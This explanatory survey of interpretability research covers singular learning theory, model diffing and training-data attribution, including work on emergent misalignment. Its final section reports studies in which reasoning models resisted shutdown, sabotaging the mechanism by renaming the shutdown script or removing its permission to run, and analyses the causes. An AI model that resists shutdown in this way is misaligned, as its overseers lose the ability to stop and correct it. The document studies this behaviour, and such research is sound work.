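ARC studied a 432-parameter network that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Its researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that compute the largest number with one item left out. This would count as progress in circuit research, but they could not use it to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. They would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough. Volunteers have since described more of the neurons, but ARC wants the correlations between neurons deduced from the weights, not measured by running the network.

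ARC argues that researchers who want to understand language models completely have put more effort into partly understanding huge models than into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It also points out that a language model can easily do every task in AlgZoo.

### Whether the theories can scale

AlgZoo gives some reason to doubt that this approach can work for large models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts of the process are already useful, as with the learning rate. They add that experiments on networks are easy to run and that every weight and activation can be measured, so theorists can correct their mistakes quickly. ARC makes the more ambitious conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always match sampling if one knows how the weights were selected. Wu and colleagues note that this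 would make it possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games. They have evidence only for wide random networks, and they don't know whether the conjecture holds even for very deep or narrow ones. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Idealised data is a more serious problem for belief-state geometry, since the theory makes exact predictions only when researchers know the hidden process. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics needs a theory of natural data and list this as an open problem. ARC has a similar difficulty, because its calculations need a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a bad output. For the outputs, ARC's *Competing with sampling* suggests using a "catastrophe detector", built from other AI models, that labels each output as catastrophic or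 not. ARC would then have to estimate how often the detector labels the model's outputs catastrophic, which means analysing two large networks instead of one.

Even a correct prediction may not explain how the network works. Piotrowski and colleagues addressed this objection for one small transformer by deriving what its attention heads should do. ARC argues that people may not need such an explanation. ARC's estimates are differentiable, so an engineer could use them to adjust the weights and make a rare failure less likely without having seen the failure or found the neurons responsible. But if the estimate missed the failure, the engineer would have no readable explanation to check for the mistake.

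## Explaining a network by how training changed it

Wu and colleagues suspect that estimating a trained network's outputs from its weights will require a record of its training. Other researchers use such records as their main evidence. They explain a change, either a stage of learning or the difference between two versions of a model.

Researchers can learn things from a network's training history that they can't learn from the finished network alone. Ablating the induction heads in a trained model can show that the model now needs them to continue repeated text, but not that their formation gave it the ability. Barez and colleagues describe how Catherine Olsson's team tested this in 2022. The team measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. The benefit grew sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training,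 just when induction heads formed. The team then altered the architecture so that induction heads, which normally require two layers, could form in one. With this change, one-layer models developed the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it sooner.

### Singular learning theory

*Developmental interpretability* is the search for general principles behind such stages. Its main tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Neural networks are singular models, meaning that many different settings of their weights produce the same behaviour. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to a trained network's complexity, so the theory uses the learning coefficient λ, which is lower for simpler solutions.

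Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted λ to individual trained networks. It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c*ε^λ.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss stays below ε as long as *w* is between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second network's weight can be set less precisely, so the network is simpler by this measure.

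When several weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to λ add up. The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a fourth weight with no effect on the loss would add nothing. Making the loss steeper by a constant factor doesn't change λ, so 100*w*² has λ = 1/2, the same as *w*².

The theory is about an ideal Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights but spreads probability over all of them and updates it as data arrive. After *n* examples, nearly all the probability lies in the region with the lowest *free energy*, which is roughly

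*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the loss per example at the region's best point. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and λ = 2, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and λ = 10.

| Examples (*n*) | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 86.1 |
| 500 | 262.4 | 262.1 |
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 469.1 |

With little data, the simple solution is more probable even though it is less accurate. The first term grows faster than the second, so the complex solution becomes more probable at just under 500 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 400 examples the simple solution is about 2,800 times as probable as the complex one, and at 600 the complex one is about 6,800 times as probable. A series of such switches would look like learning in stages.

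Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it:

λ(*w*\*) ≈ *n*β(E[*L*(*w*)] − *L*(*w*\*)), with β = 1/log *n*.

Here *w*\* is the set of weights that training produced, and *L*(*w*\*) is its loss. E[*L*(*w*)] is the average loss of other weights sampled nearby. The sampler works like ordinary training, except that it adds random noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards *w*\*. β controls how strongly the sampler avoids weights with a high loss, so a smaller β makes it sample more widely. The factor *n*β, which equals *n*/log *n*, converts the average rise in loss into an estimate of λ. For a million examples it is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 gives λ ≈ 724. The formula also gives the same λ as before for the earlier examples. For *w*² the average rise is 1/(2*n*β), which gives 1/2, and for *w*⁴ it is 1/(4*n*β), which gives 1/4.

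Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate in networks whose λ is known from theory. They also trained an image classifier with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered λ and raised accuracy on new images, even though training loss fell to nearly zero in most cases.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They marked a stage boundary wherever λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads.

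| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from earlier text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

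Other training runs also divided into stages. A second, smaller transformer learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. It ignored the examples at first and used them later. Then λ fell for a long time while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its last normalisation layer went to zero during this period, which may explain part of the fall in λ.

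A researcher can compute λ without knowing what to look for, but it shows only that something changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect it to detect only large changes. They also already knew about induction heads, which made two of the stages easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues call the evidence largely retrospective, because nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition.

### Susceptibilities

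A single λ for the whole network doesn't show which parts changed, so researchers began to estimate it for one attention head at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, heads with a high λ tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, while those with a low λ followed simple rules, such as matching brackets.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, went further and measured how each head responds to changes in the data. Suppose a fraction *h* of the training text were replaced by legal text. The head's *susceptibility* is the rate at which some quantity φ would change as *h* rises from zero:

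χ = (1/*n*β) · *d*E[φ]/*dh* = −Cov(φ, *L*′ − *L*).

Here φ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights move. *L*′ is the loss on legal text and *L* is the loss on ordinary text. The covariance on the right measures how much the two quantities vary together among weights sampled near the trained ones, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. If φ were instead the loss on another example, the same formula would measure the influence of a single training example.

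The "legal text" can be as small as one token in one context. Suppose a passage has mentioned Harry Potter and the word "Harry" appears again. If the changes to a head that do the most overall damage hurt the prediction of "Potter" much more than they hurt predictions of other tokens, χ is negative and the head probably helps to predict "Potter". A positive χ suggests that the head works against that prediction.

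Baker and colleagues calculated these numbers for all 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter model on many tokens, then looked for the main patterns of variation. In the strongest pattern, all the heads responded in much the same way, with opposite signs for the beginnings and ends of words. The second pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs they examined, without their having to trace any connections. But this pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variance in the first layer and about 0.4% in the second, and they could recognise it because earlier work had already mapped the circuit. In an unfamiliar model, it would be harder to tell which small patterns are meaningful.

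*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed the susceptibilities of a model of the same size through training. They were small at first and grew quickly as the model developed structure for particular patterns in the text.

The largest study so far, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), groups tokens instead of heads. It calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M, and found 510 clusters. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. About half the clusters (50.8%) matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a somewhat larger Pythia model. This agreement is useful because sparse autoencoders start from activations, while susceptibilities start from the effects of changing weights.

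Gordon and colleagues also measured responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where the clusters remained much more coherent than random sets of tokens. When they searched those larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, perhaps because sampling becomes harder as the number of weights grows. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on frontier models.

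Susceptibilities might also help developers choose training data. *Patterning* (2026) runs the calculation in reverse, starting with a desired change in the model and solving for the change in the data that should produce it. Suppose one more unit of code moves head A by 2 and head B by 1, and one more unit of legal text moves each by 1. A developer who wants to move only head A by 1 should add a unit of code and remove a unit of legal text. This assumes that the responses stay proportional to the change in the data, which is reasonable only for small changes.

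### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner's probability can shift to a distant region as soon as that region has the lowest free energy. Gradient descent moves one set of weights in small steps and may never reach that region. Also, the *n* in the formula counts examples, whereas the stages Hoogland and colleagues found are periods of training time.

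Supporters of the theory have long acknowledged this gap. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between gradient descent and Bayesian probability as an open problem. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) still noted that most of the theory's results assume Bayesian inference and that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights.

Some of them are trying to close the gap mathematically. Training on small random batches adds noise to every step, and under certain assumptions the noisy process visits each set of weights about as often as its Bayesian probability implies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this reasoning to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a looser connection. It argues that in the long run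 gradient descent follows the Bayesian probabilities, adjusted for how accessible each region is, which depends on λ. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) covers a wide range of loss functions but assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary training.

There is also some experimental support. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small autoencoders, which jumped between ways of encoding their inputs under both kinds of learning, and λ changed suddenly at the jumps. The evidence from larger networks is only indirect, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link to stages in gradient descent as conjectural.

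A more modest defence is that measuring λ or a susceptibility doesn't require the training to have been Bayesian. Baker and colleagues sample only around the weights that training produced, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also centres its calculation on a chosen set of weights. This justifies the measurements, but it doesn't explain why one stage follows another, because that explanation came from the free energy. In the usual Bayesian account, λ also rises as the loss falls, so the long fall in λ in the regression model is still a puzzle, although lowering λ at a constant loss would reduce the free energy too.

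The sampler may be a bigger problem than the theory. Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is its accuracy, because they don't fully understand how its settings affect the results. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a benchmark for comparing samplers.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

*Model diffing* compares two versions of a model, usually from before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). If fine-tuning gave a model one bad habit, an auditor who looks only at what changed can ignore almost everything else the model does. The simplest method is to run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations:

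**d** = **x**(after) − **x**(before).

The average of **d** over many texts is a direction like a steering vector, except that it comes from comparing two models on the same texts instead of one model on two sets of texts.

More elaborate methods break the difference down into features. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the differences or, if the two models have different architectures, train a *crosscoder*, which learns a single dictionary of features for both models. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found features that were more active after fine-tuning, then intervened on them to identify the ones responsible for misaligned behaviour. These features sometimes signalled misalignment before behavioural tests detected it.

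Some features that seem to come from fine-tuning were already in the model. Suppose a concept lies along the direction (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. A dictionary may list the second direction as a feature that only the fine-tuned model has, even though both models represent the same concept. A feature may also appear because the researcher used new text, not because the model changed. To guard against this, one method updates an autoencoder first on the original model with the new text, then on the fine-tuned model with the old text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new text. Only features that first appear in the last step are likely to come from fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues advise treating even these as hypotheses, since a model can have a feature without using it.

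Subtracting a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards can reveal what it was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on a narrow subject and could identify the subject from this difference, even on unrelated text. For instance, if a model had been fine-tuned only on false claims about baking, the difference might point towards baking even on the opening words of a news report. When the researchers steered the models with the difference, the models wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

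Artificial models may make this easy. A model that sees only one subject during fine-tuning can learn to favour it all the time, because nothing in the data penalises this. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how its makers trained it. Good results in audits of models with planted traits may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same methods would detect traits that emerge by accident during long and varied training.

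Subtraction also requires access to both sets of activations, which closed models don't provide. Researchers can instead give both versions of a closed model the same prompts and have a language model summarise how the answers differ. Barez and colleagues report that this approach matched an autoencoder-based method on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

### Predicting and shaping what a model learns

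Researchers can compare two versions of a network only after the training is over. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to step in earlier. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues would rather find out why training produced the bias and how to prevent it.

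They make a similar criticism of interpretability, where most circuit studies examine one model at one point in training. Later work found that neurons that respond to a single class of image, which once looked like a promising way to understand image classifiers, harm performance and are left over from early training. Sparse autoencoders also find plausible features in networks with random weights, so a convincing feature isn't necessarily something the network learned. Comparing a trained network with the same network before training is a way to check that takes little compute.

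Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is predicting a property of a model before training ends. Developers can already predict the loss, but other properties are more difficult. For example, researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they see late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but better methods later confirmed the effect. Nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise, although partly trained versions of the model give better predictions than fully trained smaller models.

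The second ability is intervening during training. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the attention patterns that track syntax in a language model, which delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows them. The third is designing the training to produce a chosen result. Barez and colleagues describe three 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on differently filtered data, which showed that filtering can remove knowledge related to biological hazards. Finer control is not yet possible. For example, a developer might want an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the real proportion of women in it. Training data with the same proportions isn't enough, and no known method works reliably.

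Barez and colleagues call this programme *interpretability across time*. It overlaps with developmental interpretability, but it aims to predict and control what models learn, while developmental interpretability mainly tries to explain how learning unfolds. Biderman and colleagues think a theory that predicts nothing is hardly a theory, but they don't regard prediction as sufficient, because someone could fit a curve to past training runs without understanding them.

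Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary and want a science of training to supplement them, not replace them. This addresses the objection that companies are releasing models now and can't wait for such a science. They also don't oppose fine-tuning, which is itself a kind of training. Habits such as sycophancy arise mainly during fine-tuning, so it is a natural place to look for their causes.

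Limited access and high cost are harder to overcome. An outside auditor with only the finished model can't see how it changed during training, and few developers publish intermediate versions. The best evidence comes from changing the training data and retraining the model, which is so expensive that researchers have rarely done it at a realistic scale.

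## Explaining a behaviour by the training examples behind it

*Training data attribution* is a family of methods for estimating how a model would change if particular examples were removed from its training data, without retraining it, or for finding the examples most worth removing. Removing each example in a large dataset in turn and retraining the model would take too much computation. These methods explain a behaviour by the training examples that led to it, whereas research on stages of learning explains it by when and how it formed.

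The underlying question is how an output would change if developers removed an example from the training data or gave it more weight. Similarity between the example and the output is not enough to tell, because a similar example can have had no effect, and examples can also affect outputs that look quite different from them.

### Matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for text that also appears in a model's output. According to Barez and colleagues, the tool starts at each word of the output and finds the longest passage from there that occurs word for word in the training data. It then discards passages contained in longer ones. An alphabetical index of the data makes the search fast. For an answer about Celine Dion, one match was "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

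A match shows only that the model could have copied the passage. The model may have learned Dion's birthplace from hundreds of differently worded pages, and would then have written the same thing without this one. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that every renamed variable breaks a match, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranks first.

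### Influence functions

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the counterfactual itself. If *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the model's loss on a test answer, the influence of a training example *z* is

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which shows how that loss changes with each weight. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of *H* gives how far the weights would move if the example counted for more in training. They move less in directions where moving would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The first term, ∇*f*, shows how that movement changes the test loss. With *N* training examples, dividing the influence by *N* estimates the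 effect of adding one more copy of *z*, and reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing it.

Suppose a network has two weights, the test gradient is (1, 2) and the training gradient is (3, −1). If the curvature is 1 for both weights, the influence is −(3 − 2) = −1, so giving the training example more weight would lower the test loss. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and still 1 for the second, the influence is −(3/4 − 2) = 1.25, so giving the example more weight would raise the test loss. Ignoring curvature can therefore make a harmful example look helpful.

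The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and that the Hessian has an inverse, which it may not.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) dealt with both problems by replacing *H* with a similar matrix that always has an inverse, then approximating that matrix with EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats layers as independent and builds each layer's part from much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact matrix would have 10¹² entries. EK-FAC replaces it with two main matrices of a million entries each.

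With this replacement, the method estimates something slightly different, namely how the model would change if it had to fit the example a little better while keeping its weights and predictions close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss larger reorganisations, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the curvature matrix by following the training process. Their method, TracIn, uses the fact that a training step on *z* moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), where η is the learning rate. The loss on a test example therefore changes by about

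−η ∇*L*(test) · ∇*L*(*z*).

With the earlier gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves the weights by (−0.3, 0.1). The predicted change in the test loss is 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0.1 = −0.1, a reduction. TracIn adds up such reductions over all the steps that used the training example. In practice, researchers save a few versions of the model during training and compute the sum using only those.

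Garima and colleagues tested this on an image dataset in which they had given 10% of the images wrong labels. They ranked the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. This influence should be high for a mislabelled image because little else in the data supports its label. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half when they ranked the images using influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

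TracIn scores a training example by the effect it had during training, while influence functions estimate how the model would differ without it. The difference matters when the data contain duplicates. If a dataset has two copies of the example that taught a model some fact, deleting one may change nothing, so influence functions may give each copy a low score, while TracIn gives credit to both.

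### Larger models and more abstract influences

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion. In one test, they searched for the pretraining text that had most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The researchers concluded that such role-play came from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

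Influence also depended heavily on word order. The researchers invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much different training texts would help a model complete it. Texts that put the name before the office had much less influence. Deleting the office from those texts didn't reduce their influence further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Training may still teach the reversed relation in ways that influence functions can't detect.

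In a 22-billion-parameter model, typical answers depended on many training passages. The most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Famous quotations were an exception, since the top passages always contained the quotation itself.

### Concepts instead of single answers

An influence function explains one answer, including its incidental wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advised a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues replaced ∇*f* with the gradient of **v**·**x**, where **x** is the model's activation and **v** is a direction representing a concept, in this case "evil".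 The most influential data then concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of bad ones, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Such data can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow subject also misbehaves on others. The researchers ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained. Concept Influence predicted the results better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Training on the full set of code examples produced an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen for high influence produced a score about ten times as high.

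They also tried a shortcut that scores each example by how far its activation lies along **v**, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a set of real conversations, a model trained on the 5% of examples that the shortcut rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. But the shortcut sometimes failed completely when the training data were unlike the test questions, as with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The shortcut is also still a form of matching, by meaning instead of wording, so only retraining can show that the examples it finds affect the model's behaviour.

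In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features that control emergent misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the sources of those features. They found stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible origin, but the evidence is only correlational until someone retrains a model without such stories.

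### Tracing unwanted behaviour in real models

The best evidence that attribution works outside artificial tests comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). It concerns OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of training used pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

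The researchers averaged the difference in activations between compliant responses and refusals to such requests. For every training pair, they computed the difference between the preferred and the rejected response, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences aligned. In the top pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They then changed the data and retrained:

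| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Removing data written by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Ranking the data this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. It also led to the largest reductions at this scale, but the other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

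Developers of closed models have also traced problems to training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that Anthropic found datasets that had caused Claude to make up details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality wrote 2.5% of responses but accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it also mentioned goblins often.

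### Behaviours with no small set of causes

Goodfire's approach assumes that an identifiable part of the data is responsible for a behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that this assumption is often false. They first checked their methods on a case with a known cause, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible.

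| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

They then applied the methods to ordinary habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit was generally no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples called someone's feelings or concerns valid, yet the model still told users this. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't make the model use bold text in fewer answers. Training only on coding problems still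 produced most of the habits.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning data makes the model adopt it. If so, the habits depend on the fine-tuning as a whole rather than on any particular example, and a ranked list of examples would be misleading. They trained only a small set of added weights on 1% of the fine-tuning data, so full training might give different results. Refusing harmful requests was the only habit they could reliably filter out. This fits Goodfire's result, which also concerned refusals, and suggests that Goodfire's success may not extend to other behaviours.

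### Error, chance, cost and access

Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because the model learns from responses it generates during training, which vary from run to run. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model three times to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", giving extra reward to certain early responses. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining weakened the habit, while removing random ones had no effect.

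Gradient-based methods located the relevant training steps more than four times as well as chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the habit, did about as well. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual responses, the leading method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. Generating a new set of responses from the second model reduced the method's score from 0.62 to 0.53. With only one run, the conclusion could therefore have depended on which run it was.

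Researchers can average out such randomness by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression that predicts the output from which examples each model saw. This measures the effect of the data instead of approximating it, but training so many models takes a lot of compute. Even one set of influence scores for Rosser and Lee's 25,000 examples took about two hours on eight H200 processors. All these methods also require the training data, so an outsider who has only a model's weights can't use them, though they can still look for circuits. This is why so much of the research uses OLMo.

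### Data explanations and circuits

Tracing a behaviour to its training examples shows a developer what to change before training the next model. A complete circuit for OLMo 2's responses to harmful requests would have shown how the model came to comply with a particular request, but it would not have explained why the model had learned to comply, because it would not have revealed that thousands of preference pairs seem to have had their labels reversed.

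However, a list of training examples doesn't show how the model computes its output. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" would cause errors in GPT-2 small, which they could not have predicted from a list of influential texts. A circuit also identifies components that a developer can change in the trained model, whereas acting on a data explanation usually requires retraining.

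## Explaining a model from its behaviour and written reasoning

A researcher who has neither the training data nor the money to retrain a model can still look for the cause of a behaviour. She reads the model's chain of thought for clues, edits the prompt in a way that should change the behaviour if her guess is right, and runs the model many times to see whether the behaviour changes. She doesn't examine weights or activations, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the work takes much the same skills as circuit research, because choosing a precise edit to a prompt is fairly similar to designing a careful patching experiment.

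### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported in *shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had shown the same behaviour less often, and described the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

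In the team's version of the experiment, the model runs a command to get each maths problem and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that running the command again will shut the model down. If the model complies, it can never submit its answers. The team counted an episode as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately, which Gemini did in 7% of 1,000 episodes. Most of the other 93% did not meet Palisade's definition of sabotage. For example, the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its results.

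The team then told the model in advance that it might receive a shutdown notice and must comply. Compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining episodes, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the main task or at least keeping its progress. The team therefore suspected that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. If so, the resistance should disappear either when the instructions specify which takes priority or when the shutdown no longer interferes with the task.

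| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No priority stated, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 episodes each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 episodes under each of these conditions, so its true failure rate under each is probably below about 0.3%.

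The last condition is the best evidence against a survival drive. A clear order might override such a drive without removing it, but in this condition the team gave no order about priority. A survival drive would have given the model as much reason to resist after finishing its task as before.

The study doesn't rule out a weaker preference for survival, as the team acknowledges, or resistance in other settings. The result also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. Some resistance remained even with Palisade's most explicit prompt, which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". When DeepMind's team tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompt. DeepMind's prompt also told the model to keep running the command after the notice, because Gemini had sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing,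 which counted as a failure. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and also finds that the behaviour depends on the prompt. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions.

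The model may also not have believed the threat. In 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, Gemini's written reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. With the warning, the share rose to 89%. In these episodes, Gemini may have been trying to solve the puzzle, in which case its behaviour would reveal little about how it would respond to a real threat.

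One commenter objected that the study addresses the wrong question. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model may work out that it should avoid shutdown without valuing its own survival. The commenter saw Gemini's reasoning about its unfinished task as an example of this problem, and a clearer prompt as a fix for only one case. Another commenter replied that the experiment provides evidence only of Gemini protecting one assigned task, not of a general tendency to stay running. They agree about what Gemini did but disagree about how far the behaviour will generalise, and editing this prompt couldn't settle that. The DeepMind team regards the behaviour as a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions rather than as evidence that the model has its own agenda.

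### Which sentences matter

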